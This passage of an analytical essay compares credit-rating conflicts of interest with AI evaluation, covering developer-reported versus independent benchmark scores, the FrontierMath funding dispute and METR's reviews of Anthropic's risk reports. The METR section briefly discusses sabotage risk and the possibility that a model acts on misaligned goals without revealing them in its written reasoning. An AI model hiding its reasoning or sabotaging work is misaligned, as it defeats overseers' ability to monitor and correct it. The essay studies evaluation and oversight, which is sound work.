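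That finding is compatible with Strobl and Xia's. If S&P normally grades companies one notch lower than Egan-Jones, but only half a notch lower when it especially wants their business, then it is stricter on average and still favors those companies by half a notch. The average gap between two agencies mostly reflects how strictly each one usually grades, which evidently differs between S&P and Fitch even though issuers pay both. To find the effect of the fee, researchers have to measure how the gap changes when the incentive changes, as Strobl and Xia did and as Jiang and colleagues did with the 1974 switch.

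All this evidence is about corporate bonds, not the mortgage products that failed in 2008. Companies publish accounts, and by the 1970s the agencies had decades of experience rating them. The grade of a mortgage CDO depended much more on an assumption about how many borrowers would default together. A bias of a fifth of a rating category is also too small to explain why most of Moody's Aaa CDO tranches from 2006 failed. Fees may have had more influence on CDO ratings, where analysts had more room for judgment, but the corporate studies can't show that they did.

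### Reported and independent scores on GPQA-Diamond

No one has studied a change in who pays an AI evaluator, as was done for the 1974 switch. The closest data compare developers' scores for their own models with outsiders' scores for the same models. Epoch AI made this comparison on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The last two columns give the reported score minus Epoch AI's score, and the standard error of Epoch AI's score.

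| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

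None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. But its test could have missed smaller overestimates. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer's reported score had to be 4 to 6 points above Epoch AI's for the difference to be significant.

Pooling the results gives a more precise test. Mistral didn't publish a score for its model, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported, six are higher than Epoch AI's. If gaps in either direction were equally likely, six or more would be higher about 6% of the time. The average gap is 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, its standard error is 1.0, and a 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to +3.1. Developers may overstate their scores slightly on this test, or not at all, but these figures are hard to reconcile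 with an average exaggeration of 5 points.

The standard error of 1.0 could be too large or too small. Much of Epoch AI's uncertainty comes from which questions the test happens to contain. The developers' models answered the same questions, so the true error of the gap may be smaller. But a fault in Epoch AI's set-up could lower several of its scores at once, and then the seven gaps would not be independent evidence.

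Epoch AI has also received money from two of the seven developers. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath from it, and xAI, which makes Grok, paid it to test Grok 4. If those payments had made Epoch AI lenient, its scores for GPT-5 and Grok 4 should be unusually close to the developers' own, or even higher. The average gap is 0.9 points for those two models and 1.3 for the other five. The difference of 0.4 points has a standard error of about 2, so it is almost no evidence of whether the payments affected the scores.

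### A five-point gap

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a larger comparison, found a larger gap. It matched 194 developer-reported scores with outsiders' scores for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). Sam Donahue carried out the comparison as a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which supports AI safety research.

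Some of the project's published figures are inconsistent. Donahue (2026), in *About This Project*, counts 449 models and 350 benchmarks, while the project's home page lists 447 and 291. The p-value for a difference between American and Chinese developers is 0.13 in one place and 0.29 in the other, though neither is significant. The differing figures seem to come from different versions of the data. The 194 pairs and the 5.0 points are the same in both places.

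A more important inconsistency is that SPAR's *How We Built This* describes an example matched pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the overall mean, which it can't be if the mean is 5.0. It could be typical of most pairs if a minority with very large gaps pull up the mean, and the home page does describe a long tail of large gaps. The confidence interval also implies that gaps vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 11 points if the pairs are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, since one model can appear on several benchmarks, and in that case the interval is too narrow.

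Large gaps are to be expected when the two sides use different harnesses. Donahue graded the pairs by how well they matched. Gold pairs match on model, benchmark and method, silver pairs are uncertain on one of these, and bronze pairs explicitly differ in method. Where the documentation was unclear, Donahue used a language model to judge whether the methods matched. But the headline figure isn't broken down by grade, so it doesn't show how much of the gap remains when both sides test in the same way. Donahue's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning models when choosing which version of a model to compare.

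Harnesses could plausibly account for the whole 5 points. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 scored 25% with the usual token limit and 29% with a limit ten times higher, so one setting moved the score by 4 points with the same evaluator and model. The average gap of only 1.1 points on GPQA-Diamond also fits this explanation, because a harness does less in a multiple-choice test than in a long coding task. But outsiders can easily repeat a multiple-choice test, which may discourage developers from exaggerating.

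Even if different harnesses explain the gap, the funding tie might have influenced the choice of harness. A developer that knows its model well may pick the harness that shows what the model can really do, in which case the outsider's score is too low. Or it may try several and report the highest score. The average gap for the gold pairs would help here, because a gap that persisted under matched methods would be much harder to attribute to skill.

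### OpenAI's score on FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath involved a hidden funding tie as well as a large gap between two scores. Epoch AI wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay for 300 problems. OpenAI owns the problems and was to have all the questions and all the solutions except those to a 50-problem holdout set, which Epoch AI was still finalizing in January 2025. Epoch AI can test any company's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems, so OpenAI's rivals can't run the full test themselves.

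Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath benchmark. It asked before launching the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the disclosure was a one-line acknowledgement in a revised version of the FrontierMath paper. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark did not know about OpenAI's role.

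Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, reported that OpenAI had apparently instructed Epoch AI to tell nobody. Epoch AI, in a slightly different account, says the agreement allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it should have done so more systematically.

OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI had run the test itself. It already had the problems and their solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, accused the company of staging the presentation to make it look closer to human-level AI than it was. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

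The secrecy was a good reason to check the score but weak evidence that the score was wrong. Companies often keep contracts confidential, and OpenAI might have wanted to hide its interest in mathematics from competitors whether or not it meant to misuse the problems.

Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. This was 15 points below OpenAI's own score, a gap about four times its standard error, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three others: OpenAI may have used a better harness, given the model more compute, or tested it on different problems, since OpenAI used an early set of 180 and Epoch AI a later set of 290.

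The choice of problems can't account for the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If the 290 included all 180 older problems, and all 29 correct answers were to older problems, the model's score on the older set would still be only 29/180, or 16%.

The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the preview it had tested in December, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. That result comes from a different test and evaluator, so it is good evidence that OpenAI released a weaker model than the one it announced. Customers who relied on the 25% would have been misled about what they were buying, even if the number accurately measured the preview.

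A change of model is a less natural explanation for the gap between the scores of o3-mini, a smaller model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of 32% with Epoch AI's 11%, and emphasizes how each side prompted the model and which tools it had. In OpenAI's test, o3-mini also did nearly as well on the hardest of the benchmark's three tiers at the time as on the full set, while Epoch AI found a much higher success rate on the easiest tier. Memorized answers would produce scores as even as OpenAI's, because recalling an answer is as easy for a hard problem as for a simple one, but so would a harness that helped most with hard problems.

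Epoch AI's conduct is some evidence that its client's money did not sway it. It published a score for o3 well below the one OpenAI had advertised, even though OpenAI had by then commissioned more work from it. xAI paid for the test of Grok 4 and supplied free computing, but Epoch AI reported that the model had solved 2% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Connection failures had affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally marked those wrong because time was short. When Google's Gemini models had similar trouble, Epoch AI retried each failed problem at least ten times. Epoch AI treated the paying client more harshly, but two cases are too few to show whether that is typical.

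### Problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have

Evaluators can use a holdout set to check whether access to the solutions raised OpenAI's scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has the questions and solutions for 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. It has only the questions for the other 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, and neither the questions nor the solutions for the other 20 in Tier 4. If a model had learned the solutions, it should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the rest.

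| Model and set | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (best of two runs per problem) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The figures for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, respectively. On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI saw no evidence in GPT-5.2 Pro's result that the model had been over-fitted, or tuned to the problems OpenAI had.

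That is a fair reading, but if the two groups of problems were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems may be easier, which could hide some benefit from access to the others. Epoch AI could check by comparing the two groups' results for a model from another company, which has seen neither. If Claude or Gemini also did 30 points better on the held-out problems, the gap would be due to difficulty, but if they did 50 points better, OpenAI's models would seem to have had some help with the rest.

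On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, as a critic would expect. But with only 53 held-out problems, the confidence interval runs from about −5 to +25 points, which is consistent with no contamination or a great deal of it. The data also concern models that came long after the o3 preview, so they can't settle what happened in December 2024.

Mistakes in the benchmark offer another way to check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A model that had memorized a wrong official answer would tend to repeat it, while a model that had worked out the problem would not. Epoch AI has the old answers and the models' responses, so it could compare how often OpenAI's models and other companies' models gave the wrong official answers.

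Those errors also show how large an honest mistake can be. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly intact. The faults had therefore made models in general look less capable than they were, including those of OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. A bias in OpenAI's favour would have raised its scores.

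Models have since solved most of the hardest tier. Claude Fable 5 led the corrected Tier 4 in June 2026 with about 88%, although Anthropic had no access to the problems. OpenAI then announced a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. A model must solve nearly all the held-out problems to reach 98%, so OpenAI's access to the other problems now makes little difference to its score on that tier.

### Developers are not paid outsiders

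In most of these comparisons, the evaluator with the funding tie is the developer. Besides having a financial interest, a developer knows the model better than an outsider does, has more computing power, and controls which results it publishes, so any of these could explain a gap between their scores. Even a perfect estimate of the gap would not show how an outside firm behaves when a developer pays its fees, which is the closer parallel to a rating agency.

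METR's reviews of developers' risk reports also can't show how fees affect outside evaluators, because they compare a developer's judgment with that of an outsider it doesn't pay. To estimate that effect, somebody would have to compare a firm that charges for its work, such as Apollo Research, with one that doesn't, such as METR, on the same question about the same model. Both would also have to assess a developer that pays neither of them, to separate the effect of the fee from differences in how they ordinarily work. The FrontierMath case can't provide that comparison either, because OpenAI's competitors don't have the problems and so have no scores for their own models to compare with Epoch AI's.

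### What unpaid evaluators want

Critics of this approach can object that an unpaid evaluator is not neutral. It has donors to satisfy, a mission, and often a need for access that only developers can grant. Investor-paid rating agencies have had the same problem. In January 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalized one of them, Egan-Jones, for false statements in its application for official status, as Tang, Peytcheva and Li recount in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*. Egan-Jones had claimed not to know whether its subscribers stood to gain or lose from changes in particular securities' prices, but its staff knew some clients' positions. In at least three cases someone had passed that information to its founder, Sean Egan, who was also its main analyst.

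Tang, Peytcheva and Li tested whether knowing a client's financial interest affects ratings. They gave graduate business students the output of a credit rating model and asked them to rate two companies, one safer and one riskier. Some students learned that an important client would profit if the company did well, and others that the client would profit if it did badly. The students gave higher ratings in the first case and lower ratings in the second. The bias was weaker when the company's other investors were sophisticated, perhaps because the students expected those investors to notice it. Students aren't professional analysts, but the result makes it hard to assume that investor-paid ratings are an unbiased benchmark.

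Investors' interests also complicate the 1974 evidence. Before S&P began charging issuers, it depended on investors, and those who hoped to buy bonds cheaply might have preferred low ratings. Some of the later rise in ratings could therefore reflect the end of one bias rather than the start of another, which would fit Bonsall's finding that the new ratings were more accurate.

An unpaid evaluator's interests do less damage if they affect all developers equally, because their effect then cancels out when we compare the evaluators' disagreement across developers. In the earlier example, A's scores exceeded B's by 6 points for developer X, which pays A, and by 2 points for developer Y, which doesn't. Suppose B's donors worry about AI and B therefore takes 3 points off every company's safety score. Without that deduction, A's lead would have been 3 points for X and −1 for Y, and the difference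 between them would still have been 4.

An unpaid evaluator's interest in one particular company can distort the comparison. If one of B's donors owned shares in Y and B raised Y's score by 2 points as a result, A's lead over B for Y would fall from 2 points to zero. The estimate of b would rise from 4 points to 6, and A would look more biased than it was. If B instead depended on X for access and favored X as a result, A would look less biased than it was. Unpaid evaluators therefore still need to disclose their donors' investments and the terms of their access before anyone uses them as a benchmark.

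The direction of an error can also help show whether it comes from an evaluator's mission or from a developer's fee. An evaluator whose supporters want the public to take AI seriously has a reason to make models look capable on every test, including ordinary programming and breaking into computer networks. A developer's fee gives an evaluator a reason to raise the programming score and lower the network break-in score. If paid evaluators report less danger than unpaid ones, either the fee or the mission could be responsible. But if paid evaluators also give higher programming scores, the unpaid evaluators' mission can't explain both differences, because it would have raised their programming scores too.

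## Departures from the evaluator's stated method

Outsiders can also check whether an evaluator followed its own stated method, meaning a procedure or threshold it published before giving the result. They can do this without having to trust the motives of a second evaluator. A departure that helps whoever is paying may be due to the payment, or it may be honest judgment, since any fixed procedure will sometimes give an answer that an expert can see is wrong.

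Rating agencies published a good deal about how they rated CDOs, so the economists John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang could compare the ratings the agencies' rules would have produced with the ratings they issued.

### How much AAA the model supported

In the 2012 published version of their study, Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs using data from an unnamed rating agency, one of the three largest. The agency used a model to estimate how much each pool of debts might lose in a very bad scenario, and its published standards fixed how bad the scenario had to be. For each grade, the agency stated the highest probability of default it would accept over a given number of years. At Fitch, one of the three, the limit for a seven-year AAA tranche was 0.08%.

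Suppose the model finds only a 0.08% chance that a pool will lose more than 30% of its value. If the tranches below AAA make up 30% of the CDO, they can absorb that loss, and the other 70% can be AAA. In general, if L is the loss rate that the pool exceeds with only the permitted probability, the model supports an AAA share of at most 1 − L. Griffin and Tang had L for every CDO, so they could calculate the agency's adjustment:

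adjustment = actual AAA share − (1 − L)

In their 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang put the average AAA share at 75.5%, while the model supported 63.4%. The average adjustment was therefore 12.1 percentage points, and 84% of adjustments were upward. The riskiest pools received the largest upward adjustments. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model figures, the model supported an average of 42.6% AAA and the agency added another 26.8 points. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing. CDOs with very different risks therefore ended up with AAA tranches of similar size. The average adjustment grew each year after 2004 and reached 18.2 points in 2007.

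The agency's model was fairly ordinary. Griffin and Tang built a simple simulation from the average features of each pool, and its results correlated at 0.82 with the agency's. The simulation supported an average of 58% AAA, slightly less than the agency's model did, so there is little sign that the agency was correcting an unusually strict model.

### Innocent reasons for the adjustments

The agencies never promised to follow their models exactly. Fitch, like Moody's, left the final rating to a committee. The agencies listed factors a committee might consider, such as the experience of the CDO's manager, insurance, or a line of credit for emergencies. A departure from the model could therefore be part of the stated method if one of these factors explained it.

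Griffin and Tang tested whether the manager's record, insurance and emergency credit explained the adjustments. Together, these factors explained less than 1% of the variation, after accounting for the model's own figure and any surplus of collateral over debt. CDOs with a larger surplus got smaller adjustments, although a surplus makes a CDO safer. Among the 408 CDOs with suitable data, adjustments were also smaller where a separate simulation of the CDO's cash flows, which the committee might have relied on, gave more favourable results. Griffin and Tang could not rule out some other good reason for the adjustments that was missing from their data.

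They also found that the agencies later downgraded AAA tranches with large adjustments more severely than the others. If the committee had seen strengths that the model missed, those tranches should have held up at least as well. An additional 10 points of adjustment raised the odds of a worse downgrade by about 21% with the full set of controls, or by about 38% with controls only for the type of CDO. The published version confirms that CDOs with larger adjustments had more severe downgrades.

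### AAA grades on an AA standard

The agency also departed from its published limit on the probability of default, which is one of the model's inputs. A looser limit makes L smaller and the AAA tranche larger. According to the published study, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs before April 2007 met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down. A committee's right to use its judgment doesn't explain this, because the agency had put the looser figure into the model before any committee discussed the result.

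From about April 1, 2007, nearly all new CDOs met the published AAA standard, but the agency kept using the looser figures when it reviewed older ones. Griffin and Tang searched its publications for an announcement of either practice and found none.

There is some evidence that this was a mistake. For tranches rated BBB or lower, the agency used stricter limits than the published ones, which is hard to explain as a favour to clients. Someone may have loaded the wrong table of probabilities. In another 27 CDOs, the loss figures were identical for all 19 grades, even though the pools were quite different. A working model would almost never produce that result, and carelessness seems at least as likely a cause as generosity. But tranches rated BBB or lower made up only about 5% of the rated value, so the error, if it was one, was lenient for nearly all of that value. And an agency that finds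 the wrong table in its software would normally correct the old ratings as well as the new ones.

The looser standard added 2.7 points to the average AAA share, much less than the committee's adjustments did. With both removed, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, three full grades lower. The 2009 draft estimated the difference in value at about $86 billion across the 916 CDOs.

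### Direction, reasons and accuracy

These results suggest treating departures as evidence of a conflict of interest when they mostly favour the party that pays, have no documented reason, and make the evaluator's predictions worse.

The direction of adjustments proves little by itself, because an honest committee will repeatedly adjust results upward if its model is too strict. A missing explanation is also weak evidence, because experts often make good judgments that they find hard to justify on paper. Poor accuracy could result from incompetence, although incompetent judgments should hurt clients about as often as they help them.

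Accuracy is the most useful of the three, because judgment that improves predictions is legitimate even if it always favors the client. It is also the hardest to check in AI evaluation, because evaluators rarely find out whether their predictions were correct.

The CDO adjustments met all three conditions, but an honest error shared by the analysts could meet them too. Analysts who were sure that house prices would keep rising might have thought the model too strict, adjusted its results upward without writing down why, and turned out to be wrong. But the average adjustment was 8.1 points for CDOs built mostly from mortgage debt and 16.0 for those built from loans to companies. Optimism about house prices can't explain why the adjustments were about twice as large for CDOs that didn't depend on those prices.

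Competition is a more natural explanation, and *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies adjusted ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. But Griffin and Tang only had data on issuers that paid for their ratings, so they could not check whether the agency would have made smaller adjustments for issuers that paid nothing, as the double comparison requires.

### Two teams in one agency

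*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) came closer to such a comparison by looking at two teams in the same agency. The rating team dealt with the banks and graded new CDOs. The surveillance team monitored the CDOs afterwards and had less contact with clients. Both used the same model, but each made its own estimates of the quality of the debts and how likely they were to default together.

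Griffin and Tang compared the estimates for 355 CDOs that the surveillance team had reported on within 180 days of the rating. The surveillance team assumed a stronger tendency for the debts to default together in 58.6% of cases and a weaker one in 38.9%. It rated the quality of the debts at least one notch lower for 36.8% of the CDOs and at least one notch higher for 9.9%. On average, its figures raised L, the loss rate for an AAA scenario, by 1.6 points.

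The teams disagreed even about pools that were complete when the agency issued its rating, so the debts that banks often bought afterwards can't fully explain the gap. The collapse of the mortgage market can't explain it either, because the gap existed before 2007. The surveillance team's figures also predicted downgrades better. The more it raised the assumed tendency of the debts to default together, the worse the later downgrades were. On its figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test for the grade, yet the agency had not downgraded those tranches.

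The comparison removes any difference between two firms' models or house styles. It may also understate the effect of fees, because issuers ultimately paid for both teams. But 1.6 points is small compared with the committee's average adjustment of 12.1. Most of the leniency that Griffin and Tang found in CDO ratings was introduced after the analysts had chosen their assumptions.

### When the model called for downgrades

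In 2020 the agencies again departed from their models when rating collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs built from company loans. Between March and August, as the pandemic damaged many businesses, S&P and Moody's downgraded about 25% of the loans but only about 2% of the value of the tranches that depended on them. A simulation based on S&P's method implied downgrades for 27.3% of tranches in 1,185 CLOs. Moody's guidance implied downgrades for 9.2% of AAA tranches, but neither agency downgraded any AAA tranches.

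CLO managers' trades are a good explanation for some of this. They sold risky loans, bought safer ones, and shifted towards loans due sooner. In the simulation, 18.8% of the AAA tranches would have failed S&P's test in August 2020 without those trades, and 8% still failed with them. The loans' prices had also begun to move together more closely, which should have made the AAA tranches riskier.

These departures favoured the issuers, and the agencies' published methods did not fully account for them. It is much less clear that they made the ratings worse. The Federal Reserve had intervened to support company debt, and an analyst who expected that support to continue could reasonably have ignored the model, but an agency worried about losing future business would have ignored it too. An AAA tranche should fail so rarely that surviving one crisis is weak evidence that it deserved the grade,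 so this case remains unresolved.

### Stated methods in AI

The closest equivalent to an agency's published standards is a developer's safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks usually include thresholds. For example, the threshold for speeding up AI research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns progress at twice the rate it had before AI began to help. Developers also publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. A system card can serve as the stated method for the next model if the developer has said it will repeat those tests, but not for the model it describes, because it was written after the results were in.

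Outside evaluators have begun to write their own rules. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. It concerns the conditions an evaluator works under, so an evaluator could comply fully and still score a model too generously.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises legally binding. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the developer still writes the framework, so a company that expects to miss a strict threshold can publish a looser one.

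The timing of a change matters because a developer that revises a threshold after it knows the result may have chosen the new threshold to fit the model. This is less of a concern when the revision comes first. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes to its policy since the previous report. To judge whether that change was made to fit a model, an outsider would also need to know what the company's internal measurements showed when it made the decision.

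Sometimes the stated method has stopped working. A commentary written for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that models did too well for the scores to be informative. The evaluator then has to find another method, and it would be unfair to treat the change itself as suspicious. But when the evaluator chooses the replacement, it probably has a good idea of what each option would show.

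### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public record of how a developer's judgments compare with its evidence. Anthropic's employees write the reports. METR, an unpaid evaluator, has usually agreed with the main conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning.

In the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. They described the report as practice for possible future obligations, so there was little established method to depart from.

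METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) supports the conclusion that the risk was low. METR mainly objected to the claim that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought it possible, though unlikely, that the model would act on bad goals without spelling them out in its written reasoning. METR also examined the passages Anthropic removed from the public version and found the redactions justified on balance.

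An earlier draft of METR's review had 6 significant and 17 minor criticisms. The published review had 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Reviews should lead to such fixes, but the fixes also remove evidence, so someone who looks for leniency in the published report will find less of it than METR did.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR assessed a version dated February 11 and another that it received on March 3. It described the evidence in the March version as generally clearly represented but asked for more analysis in some places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

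### A staff survey as evidence

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was too small, the answers were too coarse, and the wording was a problem. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to this kind of question. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

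The miscount favoured Anthropic if, as seems likely, a negative answer meant that the model could not do the work. In a hypothetical survey of 15 people, one answer is nearly 7% of the sample. But people also miscount a single answer when they have no motive to do so.

METR also objected more broadly that Anthropic's argument concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research, when a model might speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. METR repeated this point in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

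METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the original report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field. This case therefore fails the accuracy condition. METR thought Anthropic had reached the right answer with a weak argument, and it did not accuse the company of breaking a rule. The episode looks more like an immature method than a departure from a stated one, although a financial interest could make people less likely to question weak evidence for a conclusion they like.

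### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August 2026 risk report contained several judgments that went against Anthropic's interests. The company raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher than before, after finding that one of its automated filters had contained a gap for eleven months.

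Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It did neither, and the reviewers said they had not changed any conclusions during the company's review. The possibility of a veto can still lead reviewers to soften a criticism before anyone objects, but METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic in May makes that less plausible here.

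The section on automated research caused more trouble. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public version with what METR had learned from the private one. The public version described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

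In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

Anthropic hadn't clearly departed from its stated method, because an estimate of 1.97 is below the threshold of 2. But nobody can measure a company's rate of progress to within 2%, so the figures could not show which side of the threshold the company was on. The threshold was also meant to give early warning, which is a reason to take a near miss seriously.

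The difference between the two versions is better evidence of leniency than the estimate itself. A poor method could have led Anthropic to a wrong number, but it would have affected the private and public reports equally. Someone decided that the public version did not need to mention that the company might already be past the threshold. That person may have wanted to reassure readers, to keep competitors from learning too much, or just to shorten the sentence. The omission made Anthropic look safer, and no public explanation is known. But it is only one sentence in a 186-page report that also contained unwelcome news.

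### METR's own measurement

On the same day, METR published its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

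METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

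When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did. If the earlier scores were too low, the August wording would be more accurate than it now looks.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions mattered. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

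This was a big change from October 2025, when METR thought the redactions were small and mostly justified. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, inferred that the hidden evidence made a stronger case for acceleration than the public evidence. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If he is right, the redactions made the situation look less alarming. But a company trying to hide the acceleration would be unlikely to let METR announce that progress had doubled, and details of how to speed up AI research have commercial value. Still, the redactions force outsiders to trust METR's reading of evidence that both METR and Anthropic found difficult to interpret.

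People without Anthropic's financial interest had also expected slower progress. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A shared tendency to underestimate AI progress could explain a low estimate from Anthropic. It doesn't explain the sentence missing from the public report, since Anthropic had already written privately that the factor might exceed 2.

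Mowshowitz also quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, five days after METR's reports appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration, so the statement was consistent with the policy and was not an admission that the August report had been wrong.

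METR's review may have prompted the statement, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway. A securities filing is written for investors, who may welcome the news that a company is improving its products twice as fast. Anthropic therefore had a financial reason to emphasize its progress in November that it did not have when it argued in its risk report that the risk was low.

### Cases at other developers

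Public disputes about other companies have mostly concerned what their rules required. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and published one about three weeks later. Critics said this broke Google's promises to governments about reporting on its safety tests. Google replied that it had tested the model and used experimental releases to gather feedback before a full launch. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable.

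Both companies read their commitments narrowly when a broad reading would have meant more work or a delay. They departed from those commitments only if the broad reading was correct. Neither case shows that a company got a lenient result from its tests, but the missing documents made it harder for outsiders to check whether one did.

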